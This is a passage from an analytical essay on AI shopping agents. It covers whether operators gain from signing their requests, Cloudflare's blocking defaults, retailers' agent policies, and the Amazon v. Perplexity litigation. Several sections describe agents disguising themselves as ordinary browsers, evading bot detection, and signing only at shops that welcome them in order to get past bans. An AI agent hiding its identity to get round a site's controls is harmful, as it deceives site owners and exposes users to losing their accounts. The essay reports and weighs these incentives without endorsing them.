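| 40 | 20 | 40 | 70 | 68 |
| 30 | 20 | 50 | 70 | 65 |

Signing raises an agent's chance of success from 70% to 100% at a shop that welcomes signed agents, but lowers it from 70% to zero at a shop that bans them. The operator therefore gains from signing only if the shops that welcome signed agents outnumber those that ban them by more than seven to three.

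The table also shows how the group of signed agents could shrink. In the second row, the operator loses two visits by signing, so it stops signing. Shops that made exceptions for signed agents then see fewer of them, and some drop the exception. That leads to the third row, where an operator loses five visits by signing and more operators stop. Agents built for abuse probably never signed under an address worth keeping, so the bans mainly push honest agents out of the signed group.

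Better detection of unsigned agents would change the result. If the shops' defences stopped an unsigned agent on 60 visits instead of 30, an agent visiting the shops in the second row would succeed on 40 visits without a signature and 56 with one, even though 20 shops would still ban it. Wang and colleagues found mixed evidence on how well sites can detect agents. Their classifier detected agents easily, but Cloudflare's free controls missed six of the seven.

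An operator can also sign at some shops and not at others. If it signs only at the 40 welcoming shops in the second row, it succeeds on 82 visits, more than if it always or never signed. OpenAI's advice to run Dots on the customer's own computer after a block could have a similar effect. But at the 20 shops that ban agents, the operator's customers are using an agent in breach of the shop's rules.

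### What recognition can buy

The case for signing is that a recognised agent can avoid blocks meant for unknown bots. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday's AI Paradox* reports that Target lets agents shop for its customers but has sometimes blocked automated shopping tools unintentionally. CAPTCHAs and other security checks can also interrupt an agent at checkout. A shop that wants the sale could use signatures to avoid both problems.

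Some companies want sales from AI agents. Shopify's president told investors in November 2026 that AI shopping agents were selling 3.3 times more than on the previous Black Friday, although he gave no exact figures. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports his remark and quotes Joseph Levi, head of Noise Media Group, who advises brands to let agents buy as well as browse unless there is a clear reason not to, such as a risk to highly sensitive data.

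American Express may treat recognised and unrecognised agents differently. It already covers registered agents' mistakes, and in late November it told customers that agents signing in with their credentials might no longer be able to connect, according to a reader's report in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). If so, cardholders would have a good reason to choose a registered agent.

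The roughly 50 applications a week for Cloudflare's directory also suggest that many operators expect to benefit from recognition, though the directory covers crawlers as well as agents. Their gain is less certain, because nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often signed and unsigned agents face CAPTCHAs or blocks. Operators would need that comparison most for the calculation above.

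### How many agents sign

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agent products, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests. Seven products published stable User-Agent strings and IP address ranges that a site could check. Six used browser names and connections that resembled ordinary human traffic. For 16 products, the operators did not clearly explain how their agents access websites or handle CAPTCHAs and robots.txt.

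The Index didn't capture every signer. Cloudflare had already listed others, such as Goose, in August 2025, and more operators have started signing since. Google is testing Web Bot Auth with some of its traffic, including Google-Agent, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Is Testing New Bot Authorization Standard*. Only some of Google's automated clients use the protocol, and they don't sign every request. Google therefore advises sites to keep checking IP addresses, reverse DNS and User-Agent strings. A site that blocked every unsigned request from Google-Agent would turn away genuine ones.

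These are counts of products, and shares of traffic could be very different, since one widely used agent that signs its requests could send more than 20 that don't. There seems to be no published study of the share of agent traffic that is signed. Cloudflare or Akamai could easily count the signed requests on its own network, but to calculate the share it would also have to count the unsigned ones. Some of those come from agents running on users' own computers, and a site may mistake these agents for people.

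Estimates of how much agents buy vary widely because they measure different things. Bain & Company, a consulting firm, puts agents' share of e-commerce transactions worldwide at 0.4%, according to Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare*. Salesforce, which sells software to retailers, predicted that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion in online sales during the week around Black Friday 2026, or about 21%. Salesforce's figure can include a shopper who asks a chatbot for advice and then buys the product herself, but Bain's does not. Andrew Lipsman, an independent analyst quoted in Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026), says most consumers still click "buy" themselves.

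Premise 5 isn't established. Most of the products in the Index didn't sign their requests, and nobody has shown that signed requests make up a large share of the total. Some important agents do sign, and Google's trial could add a lot of signed traffic. Purchases are still few enough that one large operator's decision could change this quickly.

### Blocks on pages with advertisements

In July 2026, Cloudflare announced new defaults that would make it less attractive for agents to be recognized on part of the web. From 15 September, new domains joining Cloudflare would block AI traffic in the Agent and Training classes on pages that display advertisements. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) describes an advertisement as a sign that the site's owner meant a person to see the page. The defaults would still allow traffic in the Search class because it tends to bring human visitors back.

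Cloudflare's Agent class covers software that acts for a person, usually in real time. It includes agents such as Claude or Gemini that control a Chrome browser, and the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT. A separate class, Transact, covers checkout actions. But Cloudflare lists every purpose a bot has and applies the most restrictive rule that fits, so an agent that both browses and buys would probably still be blocked on a page with advertisements.

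The default applies to new domains and covers only pages with advertisements. Owners can change it, but many never change a default. It affects an agent only if Cloudflare recognises the agent. Suppose a user asks her agent to collect five recipes from new cooking sites that carry advertisements. If the agent signs its requests, all five sites may refuse it without their owners having considered agents. If it doesn't, Cloudflare has to recognise it some other way and may fail.

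This kind of block can apply even to well-behaved agents. An agent that sends only one request a minute still doesn't look at advertisements, so a site that lives on them earns nothing from its visit. According to Marketplace, large retailers have the same concern, because selling advertising has much higher margins than selling goods. Koen Pauwels, a marketing professor, told the programme that agents are harder for retailers to influence because they are more consistent and rational than people. Better proof of identity won't persuade a retailer to admit an agent if the retailer's objection is that nobody sees its sponsored products.

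Agents' poor performance gives retailers another reason to be cautious. Visa tested 22 AI models from 12 developers on shopping tasks, and the agents failed in about 43% of runs. In more than half of those failures, they bought something that didn't meet the customer's requirements. If agents performed this badly in real shops, more than a fifth of their shopping tasks would end with the wrong product, and signing every request would not prevent the resulting returns and disputes.

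### Terms that ban agents or admit a few

Retailers' policies already differ widely, as NDTV Profit and Digiday report:

| Policy | Companies |
|---|---|
| Admit selected agents | Walmart, Sephora, Target |
| Allow agents to browse but not to buy | Gap, Coach |
| Restrict or block outside agents | Amazon, eBay, Kohl's, United Airlines |

United prohibits the use of other companies' personal agents for tasks such as booking a flight, arguing that automated actions could breach federal aviation and transport rules. Walmart plans to let Meta's assistant, Muse, shop there within limits Walmart has set. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) reports that Shopify has also welcomed Muse.

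Amazon blocked Meta's assistant Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from it. Customers who had sent Muse to shop there saw a popup that said, "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use". According to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon objected that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods.

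Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves, but identification is evidently not enough to gain access. An Amazon spokesperson said that outside shopping services should "operate openly" and respect a company's decision not to take part. Muse could have operated openly and still been unwelcome. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company could work with outside agents if the two sides agree on commercial terms, and Amazon is reportedly reconsidering its block on Muse. Walmart's arrangement with Meta came from a deal between the companies. The woman who runs her own grocery agent can sign every request, but she has no comparable deal to offer.

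### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity shows what can happen when a site's owner wants an agent to identify itself in order to block it. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer like Chrome and includes an AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks it to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on what to do next.

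Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that it would not allow the company's AI products in its store. In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), dated 31 October, Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google Chrome and to identify its agents transparently. Amazon sued four days later. It accused Perplexity of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a person's behalf, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025).

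In the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Judge Milan Smith puts the missing identification of Perplexity's agent, the Assistant, "at the core of the dispute". Amazon had already refused to admit the agent, and a User-Agent string that showed when it was active would have let Amazon block it. Perplexity therefore had nothing to gain at Amazon by declaring it.

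Perplexity replied that Comet acts for users who have given it access to their own accounts. It argued that a user's agent therefore has the same permissions as the user, according to Search Engine Journal. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, because agents "don’t have eyeballs" to see ads, as quoted in *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* in The Indian Express.

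On 9 March 2026, federal judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. It barred Comet's agent from password-protected Amazon accounts and required Perplexity to delete the data it had collected, according to Search Engine Land's *Court restricts Perplexity’s AI shopping bot from accessing Amazon*. Chesney found that Amazon would probably win because it had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). She delayed the order for seven days, and the appeals court then suspended it during Perplexity's appeal.

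On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, cancelled the injunction. The federal anti-hacking law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person or company, so the Assistant itself can't break the law. The court also concluded that Perplexity hadn't used the Assistant to enter Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The browser on the user's computer did, so the user accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The court reached the same result under California's similar law.

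Amazon had argued that the Assistant, unlike a browser that fills in an address, acts autonomously on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The court accepted that older cases didn't fit perfectly. But the law is mainly criminal, and courts resolve real doubts about criminal laws in favour of the accused. Smith also noted that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity, which Congress was unlikely to have intended.

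The ruling is narrower than Perplexity's argument. Because the court found that Perplexity had not accessed the site, it didn't need to decide whether a user can authorise an agent that the site has forbidden. It also left open other kinds of claims and cases in which Perplexity has more control over the agent. A cloud agent might be such a case, because the operator's own machines contact the site. Cloud agents also tend to sign their requests, unlike agents on users' computers. If courts treated cloud agents more strictly, operators would have another reason to move them to users' computers and leave their requests unsigned.

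In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court left it in place on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing on 20 November, Perplexity asked the San Francisco court to dismiss the complaint (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had removed some claims but allowed those about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

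Amazon's customers were not parties to the case. The appeals court's opinion describes the many hours Amazon's staff spent on tools to detect Comet and keep it out of customer accounts, but it mentions no customer who lost an account for using Comet. Amazon seems to have directed its efforts at the agent and its operator. However, the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. A company that can't stop the operator under anti-hacking law may therefore focus more on its contract with the user.

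### When the agent stays silent

Suppose a customer shops through an agent at a site that requires agents to declare themselves, and the agent's operator has chosen not to declare it. The August ruling makes it less likely that she is breaking anti-hacking law, at least if the agent runs in a browser on her own computer, but it doesn't protect her account. The court cleared Perplexity on the grounds that the user accesses the site, and she is also the one who agreed to the site's terms. As ConductAtlas reads Amazon's terms, she could lose her account there for using an undeclared agent.

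A user whose agent doesn't identify itself would find it harder to defend herself, because no signature connects the agent's acts to its operator. If she explains that an agent was responsible, she admits that she used one in breach of the terms. Some shops wouldn't accept the explanation anyway. Best Buy, for example, treats purchases through a digital agent as the customer's own.

The operator decides whether to sign, but the customer bears most of this risk. If a site suspends 1% of accounts with undeclared agents each month, a customer using one has about an 11% chance of losing her account over a year. If the account is worth $600 to her, counting stored credit, past purchases and the trouble of starting again, her expected loss is about $68. The operator loses at most one subscriber, while its agent keeps working at shops that would otherwise block it. An operator that considers only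 its own success rate may therefore choose not to sign even when its customers would prefer that it did.

She can reduce the risk if she knows about it. She can check whether Cloudflare's public directory lists her agent, and the site's terms may say whether it allows agents. An operator could check both for her and tell her before the task starts if a shop doesn't allow agents. If the agent identifies itself at such a shop, the shop will most likely turn it away, and she will have to place the order herself.
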